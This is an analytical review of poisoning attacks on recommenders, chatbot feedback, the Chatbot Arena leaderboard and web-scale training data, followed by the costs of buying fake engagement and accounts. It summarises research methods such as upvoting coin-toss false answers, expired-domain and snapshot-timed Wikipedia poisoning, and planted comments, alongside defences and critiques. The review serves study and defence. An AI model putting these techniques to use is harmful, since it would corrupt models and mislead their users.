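The attack mostly worked against the neural networks too, with a hit ratio of 0.76% on Books for both. With half as many fake users, the hit ratio for matrix factorisation fell to 0.38% on Books and 0.03% on Arts but stayed at 0.83% on Steam.

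These percentages describe small numbers of people. The Books figures are for a group of readers with similar tastes, and each figure is a multiple of 0.0952%, or one person in 1,050, so the 1.14% reached with ten fake accounts is probably 12 readers. When the target group was a random third of all users, ten fake accounts reached 0.40%, or about 29 people, and five reached 0.012%, or less than one person on average. If the 0.40% held on a service with 100 million users, the item would reach about 400,000 people, but the attacker would need roughly 100,000 accounts.

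*IndirectAD*'s advantage over the earlier attack is also less certain than it appears in the table. In a separate detectability test on Books, with the same recommender, a random target group and 0.1% fake users, the earlier attack scored 0.31% rather than zero, and *IndirectAD* scored 0.74%. With 0.05% fake users, the scores were close, at 0.15% and 0.19%. On MovieLens, the hit ratio without any attack differed by almost half a percentage point between two sets of runs, more than the attack gained there with a single fake user.

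*IndirectAD* acknowledges that its experiments left out the cost of registering accounts, checks on whether an account's activity is consistent over time, and systems that detect bots, anomalies and networks of fraudulent accounts. It describes its results as evidence of a risk under its own assumptions and does not claim to have defeated a working platform.

### Why an attack from crawled data failed

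Aiolli, Conti and colleagues reached a more sceptical conclusion in *On the Feasibility of Crawling-based Attacks against Recommender Systems*. Their attacker was an outsider who had no data and had to collect it from the platform's public pages. They treated the site as a network of user and item pages, with a link wherever a user had rated an item, and limited their simulated crawler to 0.5% of the pages. The attacker then built fake profiles by the hand-made recipes and added them to a recommender that predicts ratings from the 40 nearest neighbours. The limits on the fake profiles were generous, with fake users at 5% and each rating 5% of the catalogue.

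The seven datasets ranged from FilmTrust, with about 35,000 ratings, to Netflix, with about 100 million. Every attack that used crawled data failed on the larger datasets, while nearly all of them succeeded on FilmTrust. No attack worked on BookCrossing, which is also small but has many more items than users and very few ratings per item. Aiolli and colleagues consider it the closest to a real shop. The target's predicted rating consistently rose by about one point, but this was seldom enough to lift the target into any user's top ten, so measuring only predicted ratings would have made these attacks look successful.

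The two studies disagree less than their conclusions do. A shortage of fake users can't explain the failures, since Aiolli and colleagues allowed fifty times the share in *IndirectAD*. Four other assumptions separate them:

- *Data.* The attacker in *IndirectAD* has the complete histories of half the users, which is plausible where a platform has released its data for research, as Amazon and Steam have. Elsewhere an attacker has to crawl.
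- *Profiles.* Aiolli and colleagues used only hand-made recipes, which exploit very little of what the attacker knows.
- *Recommender.* A nearest-neighbour system responds to fake ratings differently from matrix factorisation or a neural network.
- *Success.* A rise from 0% to 0.4% of users is a positive result in *IndirectAD*. Aiolli and colleagues plotted most of their hit ratios on a scale from 0% to 100%, where such a rise would be invisible.

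The profiles and the measure of success probably matter more than the amount of data. In most of the small datasets, a crawler that visited the best-connected pages first could uncover more than 60% of the network after visiting a small part of it. Optimised attacks also seem to work with incomplete data. In the 2021 experiments on MovieLens 1M, an attacker who knew only 30% of the ratings reached a hit ratio of 0.92%, compared with 0.99% for one who knew them all. Fang and colleagues came closest to combining a realistic crawl with an optimised attack. They gave the attacker only the ratings nearest to the target item in the network, and the attack grew stronger as they included more of the network. But they used 3% fake users, so nobody has yet shown that an attacker can succeed with both few accounts and little data.

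Aiolli and colleagues also used crawled data without creating fake accounts. From a small crawl, they correctly identified up to 65% of the nearest neighbours of a user or item on a mid-sized dataset, and up to 90% on a small one. A competitor could use this information to improve its own recommendations, and on this evidence that is more dependable than poisoning a rival's data.

### Votes on a chatbot's answers

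Some chatbot developers periodically train their models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. An attacker who votes has less control than one who writes fake ratings or web pages, because the model writes the answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this limit. The simulated attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and gives a thumbs-up whenever the false one appears. Once the developer trains on these votes, the model becomes more likely to make the false claim even when users simply ask about the subject.

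The random choice matters because of the way such training works. In the main experiments the researchers used a method called KTO, whose loss for a single vote is

1 − σ( f β [ r(x, y) − z₀(x) ] ), with r(x, y) = log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

The vote f is +1 or −1. The quantity r compares the probability of answer y to question x under the model in training with its probability under a fixed reference copy. The term z₀ is a baseline for how far the model has moved from that copy overall, β sets how sharply the loss responds, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. After a thumbs-up, training lowers the loss by making the answer more probable. A coin toss between two answers works for the attack because the model gives the false answer often enough for the attacker to upvote it, but not so often that training can barely raise its probability.

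Hillel and colleagues tested invented facts about a fictional animal, false financial news and insecure programming habits on models with 7 billion parameters. No real users took part. The researchers mixed the attacker's votes into ordinary feedback from a public dataset. In the experiment with fictional facts, 10% of the 2,000 examples were poisoned. As an upper bound, they first inserted the false examples directly into the training data, which a real user could not do. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 93% of open answers, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. They report that votes alone also implanted false claims, and that hundreds of interactions were enough.

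One person could not come close to a 10% share on a chatbot with millions of users. Hillel and colleagues cite Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, but that finding comes from pre-training and supervised fine-tuning and may not hold for votes. Hillel and colleagues also checked that GPT-5, a much larger commercial model, would produce the two statements in roughly equal proportions when asked. This shows that the first step of the attack works on such a model, though only OpenAI could test the rest. A developer would presumably also filter the votes or limit how many it accepts from one account, and the simulated pipeline did neither.

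The false financial news is the most relevant of the three cases to a competitor, because a model that repeats an invented scandal about a firm could do that firm real harm.

### Votes on a leaderboard

Firms that build chatbots also compete for places on public rankings. On Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and a high rank is valuable publicity. The site calculates each model's score r by fitting a formula to all the votes:

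r = arg min of the average of −log σ( r_winner − r_loser )

A vote adds little to this sum if the winner already has the higher score and a lot if the winner has the lower one. The scores are parameters fitted to votes from outsiders, so casting false votes is a simple form of data poisoning. The operator can undo it by deleting the false votes and refitting the scores.

To promote one model, an attacker must first recognise it from its answers. The obvious strategy is then to vote for it whenever it appears, but with more than 190 models on the site, it appears in only about 1% of comparisons. In a 2025 study, Huang and colleagues estimated that moving up one place this way takes more than 10,000 interactions for a low-ranked model and more than 20,000 for a high-ranked one.

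*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that hundreds of votes can be enough to raise a model's rank if the attacker also votes on the 99% of comparisons that don't include it. If the target is just below model A, for example, a vote for model B against A lowers A's score and may let the target pass it. Votes on comparisons without A can also help, because the formula makes each model's score depend on the others. In one simulation, this strategy lifted Microsoft's Phi-3-small by 15 places, whereas about 27,000 ordinary votes moved it by one. The same approach can lower a rival's rank.

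Min and colleagues simulated their attack using about 1.7 million published votes on 129 models, without voting on the live site. They treated 90% of the votes as history and replayed the rest as the votes of other users. They also trained a classifier to identify the anonymous models. They warned the operator in September 2024, before running these simulations. By their account, the operator already looks for bots and unusual voting patterns, discards votes when an answer reveals a model's name, and corrects for the length and style of answers. They add that a daily limit on votes from each IP address could stop an attack that needs 10,000 votes. A few hundred votes would fit under such a limit much more easily, especially if several people shared the work, but the simulation does not measure how many of those votes the operator's checks would catch.

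### What a frozen dataset leaves out

In all these experiments, the researchers train the model and then count the users who would see the target item, but they can't observe whether anyone clicks on it. On a live platform, those reactions become data for the next round of training. The promoted item may drop back down if shoppers ignore it, but if they buy it, genuine purchases may keep it up after the fake accounts have gone. A small attack could then achieve more than its hit ratio suggests. This lasting promotion is the purpose of the attack for a seller, and researchers can't tell from old ratings how often it happens.

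The timing in the simulations is also artificial, because all the fake users are present when training starts. A real attacker has to build up each account's history over days or weeks without knowing when the platform will retrain or whether it gives more weight to recent behaviour. Some of the fake activity may arrive too late for one round of training and be too old to count by the next.

Platforms also remove fake accounts. Fang and colleagues simulated this by training a detector on examples of their own attack and deleting the users it flagged. On Yelp, the hit ratio fell from 22.6% to 4.7% with 0.5% fake users, but only from 54% to 40% with 3%. Losing accounts hurt the smaller attack proportionally far more, which is a problem for a method like *IndirectAD* that relies on very few fake users. Its smallest MovieLens test used only one, so removing that account would have ended the attack.

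It is also unclear how the results scale. The studies state their budgets as a share of all users, which implies that an attacker needs more fake accounts on a larger platform. The formula from Fang and colleagues suggests that this is only partly right. How far one fake rating moves an item depends on how many people have rated that item, and an obscure product may have as few ratings on a huge site as on a small one. However, a larger site also has more items competing for the same ten or twenty places, which makes each item harder to promote. None of these experiments varied the size of the platform while holding the number of fake accounts fixed, as Souly and colleagues did with poisoned documents. Only attacks on working services, such as Yang, Gong and Cai's 2017 attack using fake visits to pairs of items, can test the combined effects of a platform's size, schedule and fraud controls.

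## Getting false data into a training set, and checking where data came from

In the experiments on language models, researchers put false documents directly into the training corpus. An outsider has to add them without access to the developer's systems, and for years most research on poisoning assumed that this was possible. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They described two ways for an outsider to place chosen data in widely used public datasets, and estimated how much of each dataset an attacker could reach.

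### Pages that change after a dataset lists them

The maintainers of many large image datasets publish a web address and caption for each image instead of the image itself, because storing hundreds of terabytes is expensive and republishing other people's pictures raises copyright and privacy problems. Anyone training on the dataset downloads the images from the original sites, perhaps years later. An attacker can change the content at those addresses in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, since the maintainer and the later user see different content at the same address.

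When a website owner stops renewing a domain name, an attacker can buy it and serve any file from the old addresses. The researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets and checked what the expired ones cost. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in the largest dataset and at least 0.61% in one of the smallest. For $60 a year, the attacker could have controlled 0.01% of any one of the datasets. In LAION-400M, that is roughly 40,000 of about 408 million images.

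Older datasets contain more expired domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for $1,000. Its maintainers had taken almost a year to collect it, and some of the domains they collected first had already lapsed.

The attack only affects people who download the images after the purchase. To see whether anyone still did, the team bought six expired domains per dataset, logged the requests, and answered each with an error message. They counted a download only when a single internet address requested at least 90% of the listed files on the domains they had bought. By that measure, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

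The attacker can't change the captions, which are part of the published list, so they must choose addresses whose captions already suit the purpose. In a simulation, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 such images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, and trained an image model on the altered dataset. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image as intended 60% of the time. A competitor would need enough lapsed domains with captions about the right product, and the study doesn't show how many exist for an ordinary kettle or car.

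The team also looked for signs that anyone had already done this. In a dataset of 3.3 million images, they found one domain that had changed hands and now served different images. It belonged to a speculator whose server returned an advertisement for every image request. They found no such domain in LAION-400M, although they could inspect only a few thousand of the roughly four million domains with altered images.

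Their remedy was a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing a single pixel produces a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code. The maintainer publishes each file's hash alongside its address. The downloader hashes each file it receives and discards the file if the two hashes differ.

After the researchers warned them, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets added hashes. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to the download program that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged. But hashes only help if people check them. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but among the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. Three large datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes.

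### Edits timed to a snapshot

Wikipedia's volunteers often revert vandalism within minutes, but a copy made in the meantime preserves it. Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live pages and instead publishes complete snapshots, which developers use for training. For the English edition, this happens twice a month and takes nearly a day. Because the copying software works through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, the previous snapshot shows when it will reach a given article in the next one:

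t_i ≈ t_0 + (t_i,prev − t_0,prev)

Here t_0 is the time the snapshot starts, t_i is the time the software copies article i, and "prev" marks the same times in the previous snapshot. Carlini and colleagues found that such predictions were usually correct to within about half an hour. They call an edit timed this way frontrunning.

They then measured how quickly editors had reverted changes over 18 months. Combining the two, they estimated that if an attacker made one well-timed edit to every article, at least 6.5% of the edits would end up in the snapshot. They did not edit any articles, and the estimate ignores limits on editing speed and bans on internet addresses, which would make an attack on the whole encyclopedia very difficult. Those limits matter less to a competitor targeting only two or three articles. The chance that a given edit ends up in the snapshot is roughly 6.5%, and the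 competitor can try again at the next snapshot, though repeated attempts may attract editors' attention.

Hershkovitz later overstated this figure, writing that attackers can poison 6% to 7% of Wikipedia's tokens, with measurable contamination of major training corpora. The original estimate was for articles, not tokens, and the researchers did not contaminate any data.

Smaller Wikipedia editions are often easier targets because their snapshots are more predictable. Of 35 non-English editions, 22 were more exposed than the English one. The median estimate across all 35 was 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%. A firm that sells in a small language market therefore has more reason to worry about its Wikipedia article than one that sells mainly in English.

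Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences. If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker wouldn't know when to edit. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so this would protect about 1 − 2.5/24, or 90%, of articles, unless the attacker keeps restoring the edit from other accounts. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Editors revert about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut the vandalism left in the snapshot to about a fifth.

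Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness. Two years later, *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, still described the snapshots as happening at known times. Both defences also depend on an editor noticing the false edit. A plausible false sentence about a product's reliability may stay up for months, in which case the attacker doesn't need to time the edit to a snapshot.

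### Comments and pages on the open web

Wikipedia is a small part of most training corpora. According to Graf and colleagues, it supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pre-training dataset. About 97% of the documents available for that dataset come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Someone who wants to get text into this archive can publish a website or post comments on other people's sites.

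Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a false comment would get from a web page into a training set:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(text extracted) × P(text not filtered out)

Researchers sampled 181,857 archived pages and found a comment system on 3.4%. In stored copies of these pages, they replaced the real comments with false ones, then ran the software that developers use to extract and filter text. The extraction step kept the false comment on 71.9% of the pages, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters. Multiplying the three rates gives an estimated 0.13% of archived pages on which a false comment could get through both steps.

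At that rate, an attacker trying pages at random would have to visit about 190,000 to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus. But an attacker can see which pages take comments. On those pages the chance of success is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, so roughly 6,300 comments would be enough. The smallest number of comments that Graf and colleagues used in the training set to bias their largest model towards a brand was about 10,000. Getting that many into the corpus would take about 250,000 posted comments.

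These figures probably overstate what an attacker could achieve. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites and treated every page with a comment system as open to strangers, so their estimate doesn't account for moderators, spam filters or closed discussions. It also starts from pages that Common Crawl had already collected, whereas an attacker has to guess which pages the next crawl will include.

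Online advertising didn't work as a way to plant false text, because the crawler doesn't save the text of automatically placed advertisements. Some developers also have a language model rewrite crawled text before training. In a test of this step, rewriting removed gibberish and other unnatural text but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims. An ordinary-looking lie about a product is therefore more likely to get through than the gibberish used in the best-known backdoor experiments.

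*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of three tools that opponents of AI had set up to obstruct data collection. Two were tarpits, which trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages. The third, Poison Fountain, supplies text and code that read normally but contain deliberate errors. The researchers found 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl from three sites running such tools, and one tarpit page in FineWeb, a pre-training dataset built from Common Crawl.

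Outsiders have already used ordinary websites to get junk into an archive that developers draw on. The search covered only sites that people had disclosed on Reddit, so the archive probably contains more than it found. The search doesn't show that any of this material changed a model, and the people who placed it were protesters with no product to promote.

### Code, labels and shared models

Developers of programming assistants collect code from public repositories, where anyone can publish. Faulty code can look sound enough to pass a developer's filters. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found invented facts, misused programming interfaces or broken logic in 66.5% of Poison Fountain's code samples. Yet 93.6% of the samples passed the published filtering process for StarCoder2, a family of code models, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The test began with code already in hand,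 and an attacker would still have to publish the code somewhere that the developer collects from.

Public repositories also host finished models, which other firms download and build on. An impostor can upload an altered model under a name that resembles a trusted one. Hershkovitz's example is PoisonGPT, a deceptive model with a name similar to that of GPT-J, an open language model. This form of model poisoning works only if a developer chooses the wrong model.

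Hired labellers can change training data without relying on a crawler to collect false data. Hershkovitz cites a study of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, in which 25% to 35% of responses looked suspicious or unreliable. He infers that a coordinated 3% to 5% of labellers could systematically change a model's behaviour. That may be right, but the study is weak evidence for it because careless workers make varied errors, while saboteurs would agree on the same wrong answer and do the rest of their work well. The study does suggest that a platform can let a lot of bad work through.

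Carlini and colleagues noticed that people rarely download the billion-image lists in full and more often use smaller datasets drawn from them, such as LAION-Aesthetics, which consists almost entirely of images from one larger list. A false image at one address can therefore end up in several datasets. If the people who compile a smaller list leave out the hashes, its users lose the protection the hashes provide.

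### What hashes, signatures and logs prove

Suppose a dataset lists a web page that compares two kettles, and the maintainer publishes the page's hash. The page's domain later lapses, and the maker of one kettle buys it and rewrites the comparison in its own favour. A developer who then downloads the page finds that its hash doesn't match the published one and discards the page.

Now suppose that the same firm wrote the original page and invented a safety fault in its rival's kettle. The maintainer lists the page and computes the hash from the false text. The page doesn't change afterwards, so the check passes in July. The matching hash proves that the developer has the same page the maintainer saw, but not that its claims were true.

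An honest owner may also correct a price on the page, in which case the hash no longer matches and the developer loses a good page. Mismatches are common. Of 3.3 million images that one dataset listed in 2018, Carlini and colleagues could still download 2.9 million in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would therefore discard more than 60% of the available images, presumably in most cases because a site had resized or re-encoded them. A perceptual hash tolerates such small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match it.

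A digital signature shows who vouches for a file. The signer uses a secret key to compute a code from the file, and anyone can check that code with the matching public key. An impostor can validly sign its own upload, so a signature protects a developer from an impostor's model only if the developer knows whose key to expect. Even then, the signature doesn't show that the signer was honest or careful.

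A provenance log records where each item of data came from and who has changed it since. The NSA recommends a signed, append-only log, meaning that people can add entries but can't remove them unnoticed. Such a log won't stop a dishonest labeller, but once the labeller is caught, the developer can use it to find all of that person's labels, remove them and retrain the model.

| Route | Check that answers it | What still gets through |
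|---|---|---|
| Listed pages that change later | Hash published with the list and checked at download | Pages that were false when listed |
| Edits timed to a snapshot | Random copying order, or a delay for review | Edits that reviewers don't notice |
| Comments and new web pages | Agreement among independent sites | One author posting on many sites |
| Code and model repositories | Signature from a known developer | Flaws in that developer's own files |
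| Hired labellers | Signed record of who made each label | False labels, until someone finds the labeller |
| Shared datasets | Signature, hashes and a log of origin | False data from before the log began |

Of the sources in the table, comments and new web pages have the weakest check on where data came from, although crawled pages supply most pre-training text. When a crawler first visits a page, it has no earlier, trusted version to compare it with.

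No public survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to count how many training datasets have provenance records that users can check. The nearest substitute is the updated list in Carlini and colleagues' paper, where eight of 13 datasets now offer cryptographic hashes. All 13 list web content for users to download, and a hash is only one part of a provenance record.

### Official guidance and legal duties

The NSA guidance, published in May 2025, has co-authors from the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends the guidance to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The guidance adopts most of Carlini and colleagues' proposals. It recommends that dataset maintainers publish hashes and periodically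 download their own data again to look for changes. It also recommends that users check the hashes, keep the data in a signed database, and abort a training run if the database fails its certificate check.

It also urges organisations to demand that suppliers of datasets and models certify their products as free from known compromised data. Such a certificate would not rule out an attack that nobody has noticed. The guidance advises organisations that can't check crawled text themselves to avoid it until better ways of establishing trust exist, and describes filtering at web scale as "a best-effort endeavor".

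Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their behaviour. Their safeguards must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning. The article does not prescribe particular checks, so a provider could comply without hashes or logs if other measures suited the risk.

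The duty would do little for most of the competitors discussed here, because the high-risk category covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and a shopping assistant or a shop's recommender would normally fall outside it. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, a report on the draft law, also interprets the requirement as applying to a whole AI system, not just the model within it. A firm that builds a hiring tool on somebody else's language model may therefore have to answer for training data it has never seen. Such a firm has a reason to ask for the assurances that NSA recommends, though a small customer may not be able to insist on them.

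### The price of using only known sources

A developer could close most of these routes by training only on sources it has checked. This is realistic for post-training, which uses smaller datasets. For pre-training, it would rule out Common Crawl, the source of almost all of Dolma 3 and all of FineWeb.

Many of the sources that developers most want to keep are also withdrawing. *Anti-AI in the Wild* cites a finding that more than 28% of the most important and actively maintained sources in C4, an older web dataset, became fully restricted between 2023 and 2024. By July 2025, over a million customers of the network company Cloudflare had chosen to block AI crawlers. A firm that plants claims about a rival, however, wants crawlers to collect them. As careful publishers leave, a larger share of the remaining data may come from people who want to influence the model.

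Data from a familiar source can also be manipulated. Hershkovitz describes how the Pravda Network, a Russian-linked group of websites, got manipulated material into several language editions of Wikipedia. A log of where the data came from would correctly list Wikipedia as the source, and a developer who trusts all of Wikipedia would accept the material.

Carlini and colleagues and the NSA both suggest checking whether web sources agree, for example by accepting a caption for an image only if the pair appears on many different sites. An attacker would then have to plant the same falsehood many times. This works best for subjects that many people write about. Thousands of independent pages discuss Boeing and Airbus, so a false claim about either would have to be repeated on many pages to be accepted. But perhaps only a dozen pages mention a small firm's kettle. A strict rule would throw out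 the true statements about it along with the false ones, while a looser rule would let a rival outnumber the genuine pages with a few weeks' work.

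## Field tests, prices and removal rates of fake engagement on live platforms

Hashes and signatures are of little use for likes and views, because the platform already records which account produced each one and when, but doesn't know who controls the account. Platforms therefore try to make false accounts expensive to open, and try to remove any that get through. Researchers have tested both defences by buying fake engagement.

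### What 252 euros bought in 2025

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, has run such a test six times since 2019. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) covers the latest round, held between September and November 2025. The team registered 28 accounts, four on each of seven platforms, and published 126 posts on non-political subjects. They then ordered engagement for the posts from ten commercial providers, who delivered 17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views. The researchers traced this activity to 30,011 accounts.

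At the stated total of €252, these 99,045 items cost about a quarter of a cent each. This price is rough, because the report also gives €252 as the cost of a separate advertising test. The report's number of shares is identical to the total of comments, likes and shares in the previous round, which suggests a copying error. But two other figures support the estimate. The researchers paid the ten providers about $230 in cryptocurrency, and in the 2024 round 24,258 items cost €58, or 0.24 cents each.

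The average covers types of engagement with very different prices. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025), a 2022 study found that ten euros bought about 90,000 views or 200 comments, so one comment cost about as much as 450 views. By 2025, ten euros bought 156,000 views on X.

The accounts were used mainly for commercial customers. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that most of the other content the accounts had promoted was cryptocurrency scams, commercial promotions and other non-political material. Many customers seem to spend little. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit found 1,307 payments to one provider since July 2023, averaging about $95, an amount even a small business could afford.

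### Removing accounts without removing their likes

The team checked how much of the engagement was still visible after four weeks and how many of the accounts still existed after five. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk, 2024), the previous edition of the report, described similar checks on six of the platforms, both after four weeks.

| Platform | Engagement left, 2024 | Engagement left, 2025 | Accounts removed, 2024 | Accounts removed, 2025 |
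|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 62% | 43% | 50% | 82% |
| YouTube | 79% | 56% | 2% | 55% |
| TikTok | Almost 100% | 68% or 83% | 3% | 4% |
| VKontakte (Russia) | 99% | 70% | 2% | 96% |
| Facebook | 93% | 79% | 25% | 39% |
| Instagram | 99% | 84% | 10% | 22% |
| Bluesky | Not tested | 100% | Not tested | 55% |

The 2025 report gives both figures for TikTok, one in a table and the other in the text. With either figure, removal improved on all six platforms that both rounds covered. The average share of fake engagement left on them fell from 89% to between 67% and 69%, depending on which TikTok figure is right. Part of the change may come from differences in the test, since the 2025 round used ten providers instead of six and waited a week longer before checking the accounts.

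When a platform closes a fake account, it may leave the account's likes in place. VKontakte removed almost all the fake accounts, but 70% of their engagement remained. Bluesky removed more than half the accounts and none of the engagement. The remaining likes may still count in lists that rank posts by likes. A recommender may also keep training on them unless the platform deletes closed accounts' activity from its training data.

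Four weeks is also a long time for a daily popularity ranking. In 2025, providers delivered an average of 76.5% of each order within 72 hours, down from about 96% in 2024. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues interpret the slower delivery as a sign that platforms are catching more of the activity as it arrives. Even so, most of an order can affect a daily ranking before the platform removes any of it.

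Complaints did little to speed up removal, so a firm that catches a rival buying likes can't count on a report to stop it. The researchers reported a sample of the accounts five weeks after the purchase, and no platform removed more than a quarter of them within five days. X had removed the most engagement without being prompted, but it removed only 2.5% of the accounts in its sample. TikTok removed the fake activity from the posts that the researchers showed it directly but left it on their other posts.

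The researchers also bought ready-made advertising accounts and used them to place advertisements. For €130 they received 206,234 views. Each view cost about ten times as much as a fake view on X, but the platforms themselves distributed the advertisements. The researchers then ordered fake comments on the advertisements. Instagram ended up with more than three times the number ordered, while Facebook let through less than 1% and TikTok none. Facebook and TikTok had left most of the fake engagement on ordinary posts in place, so they may check advertisements more strictly, although one small test can't establish the reason.

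All these removal rates come from small orders, averaging fewer than 800 items per post. Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk thought the small scale of their experiment probably helped it escape notice. A campaign large enough to boost a product on a major shopping site might lose a larger share of its engagement to removal.

### What a phone number costs

Most platforms text new users a code to enter. This is meant to tie each account to a person with a phone, but firms with banks of SIM cards will receive the code for a fee. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) found that people used disposable phone numbers mostly to get around such checks, and that messages for creating fake accounts had grown from thousands a year in 2018 to millions.

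Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, a paper in *Science*, introduced an index that tracks the price of these verifications every day. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The researchers identified 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic and concentrated on the top ten. The index uses the price lists of four of them at a time according to the university, or five according to COTSI's *Methodology*. For each combination of country and platform, it averages the vendors' prices p, weighted by the number of verifications q that each has in stock:

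average price = Σ p q / Σ q

The index averages the prices of all verifications on offer. If one vendor offers 900 at 10 cents each and another offers 100 at 50 cents, the average is 14 cents. Buyers may pay less by choosing the cheapest vendor, or more if the cheap phone numbers don't work.

In the year to July 2025, the average price was $4.93 for a Japanese number, $3.24 for an Australian one, $0.26 for an American one, $0.10 for a British one and $0.08 for a Russian one. The worldwide average for a verification was $0.10 for X or Instagram, $0.12 for Amazon, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

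The researchers also tried to open accounts with the numbers. For American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. At 26 cents a number, a buyer charged for failures would spend $1.24 per account with the first vendor and 29 cents with the second. The University of Cambridge attributes much of the difference to virtual numbers, which many platforms now block. Numbers that work reliably tend to need a physical SIM card, so the price of SIM cards affects the price of fake accounts.

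SIM cards are expensive in Japan and Australia, and buyers must show photo identification. A vendor can use one card to open accounts on hundreds of platforms, but has to recover the card's higher cost by selling those accounts. The comparison suggests that strict rules make fake accounts more expensive, but it doesn't separate the effect of the identity check from that of the card's price.

A change in the law within one country would be better evidence, but so far there is little of it. The UK passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025, but it had not taken effect when the study was published. Russia banned people from registering accounts on behalf of others, and by September 2025 vendors had suspended sales of Russian numbers, though they still sold numbers from other countries.

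That limits what any one country can achieve. Before 61 national elections, the price of a verification in the country holding the election rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. Both apps show users' phone numbers, so a foreign account is easy to spot. The researchers found no such rise for Facebook or Instagram, where an account opened with a number from one country can post about another without most users noticing. Japan's rules should therefore protect a marketplace that requires Japanese numbers much better than they protect Japanese users of a global platform.

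Police can also target the supply of phone numbers used to open fake accounts. In October 2025, officers in Latvia seized 40,000 active SIM cards from a service that rented out such numbers, as The Record's *SIM cards seized by Latvian state police* reported. TechRadar's *Massive SIM farm network powering 49 million fake accounts taken apart* linked the network to more than 49 million accounts, though it had presumably used many other cards before. The price data in the *Science* paper end three months before the raid, so they can't show whether the raid made numbers more expensive.

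WhatsApp told reporters that it screens users by technical and behavioural signals as well as phone checks, according to The Jerusalem Post. In the NATO test, Facebook and Bluesky immediately suspended accounts that the team had opened automatically, yet Facebook left 79% of the purchased engagement in place and Bluesky left 100%. Registration checks don't affect accounts that have already passed them, which are the accounts that providers rent out.

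### Why a rented account costs less than a new one

Someone who buys likes is renting accounts for a few seconds each. Suppose an account costs F to create, performs n actions before the platform removes it, and costs c to run for each action. The provider's cost per action is then

F/n + c

In the NATO price comparison for 2025, a ready-made Facebook account cost 8.6 euro cents. If the provider charges a quarter of a cent per like, it recovers that cost after 35 likes, ignoring running costs. In the experiment, each account performed only about three actions on average, which earned the provider less than one cent. The provider would have lost money by creating a new Facebook account for that order alone, but it can use the same account for many other customers.

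The formula also shows how removing accounts can raise prices. If a platform catches accounts twice as fast, n halves and the account-creation cost per action doubles. Removing half of all accounts after five weeks may have little effect, because an account can serve many customers in that time.

Providers can also save when they create accounts. The NATO team found Instagram accounts for 0.8 euro cents, far below the average of 10 US cents that Cambridge reports for the phone verification alone. Part of the gap arises because wholesalers can use the cheapest countries. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, analyse another possible cause, which is that one phone number can often verify several accounts. If a number costs K and supports m accounts, each of which needs a further c of work, then each account costs

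K/m + c instead of K + c

If five accounts share a 26-cent phone number and each needs 2 cents of other work, an account costs 7.2 cents instead of 28. Using published prices, Maleki and colleagues calculate that cost estimates which assume a separate number for each account are 1.6 to 4.3 times too high. They also cite a study of Google accounts in which 58% of the abusive accounts used numbers shared by five or more accounts. Their model doesn't include the further savings from renting the same account to one customer after another.

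They recommend that platforms limit how many accounts can share a phone number. A low enough limit removes the saving from reusing one without raising the price for an honest person who wants a single account, whereas making numbers more expensive for everyone also burdens honest users.

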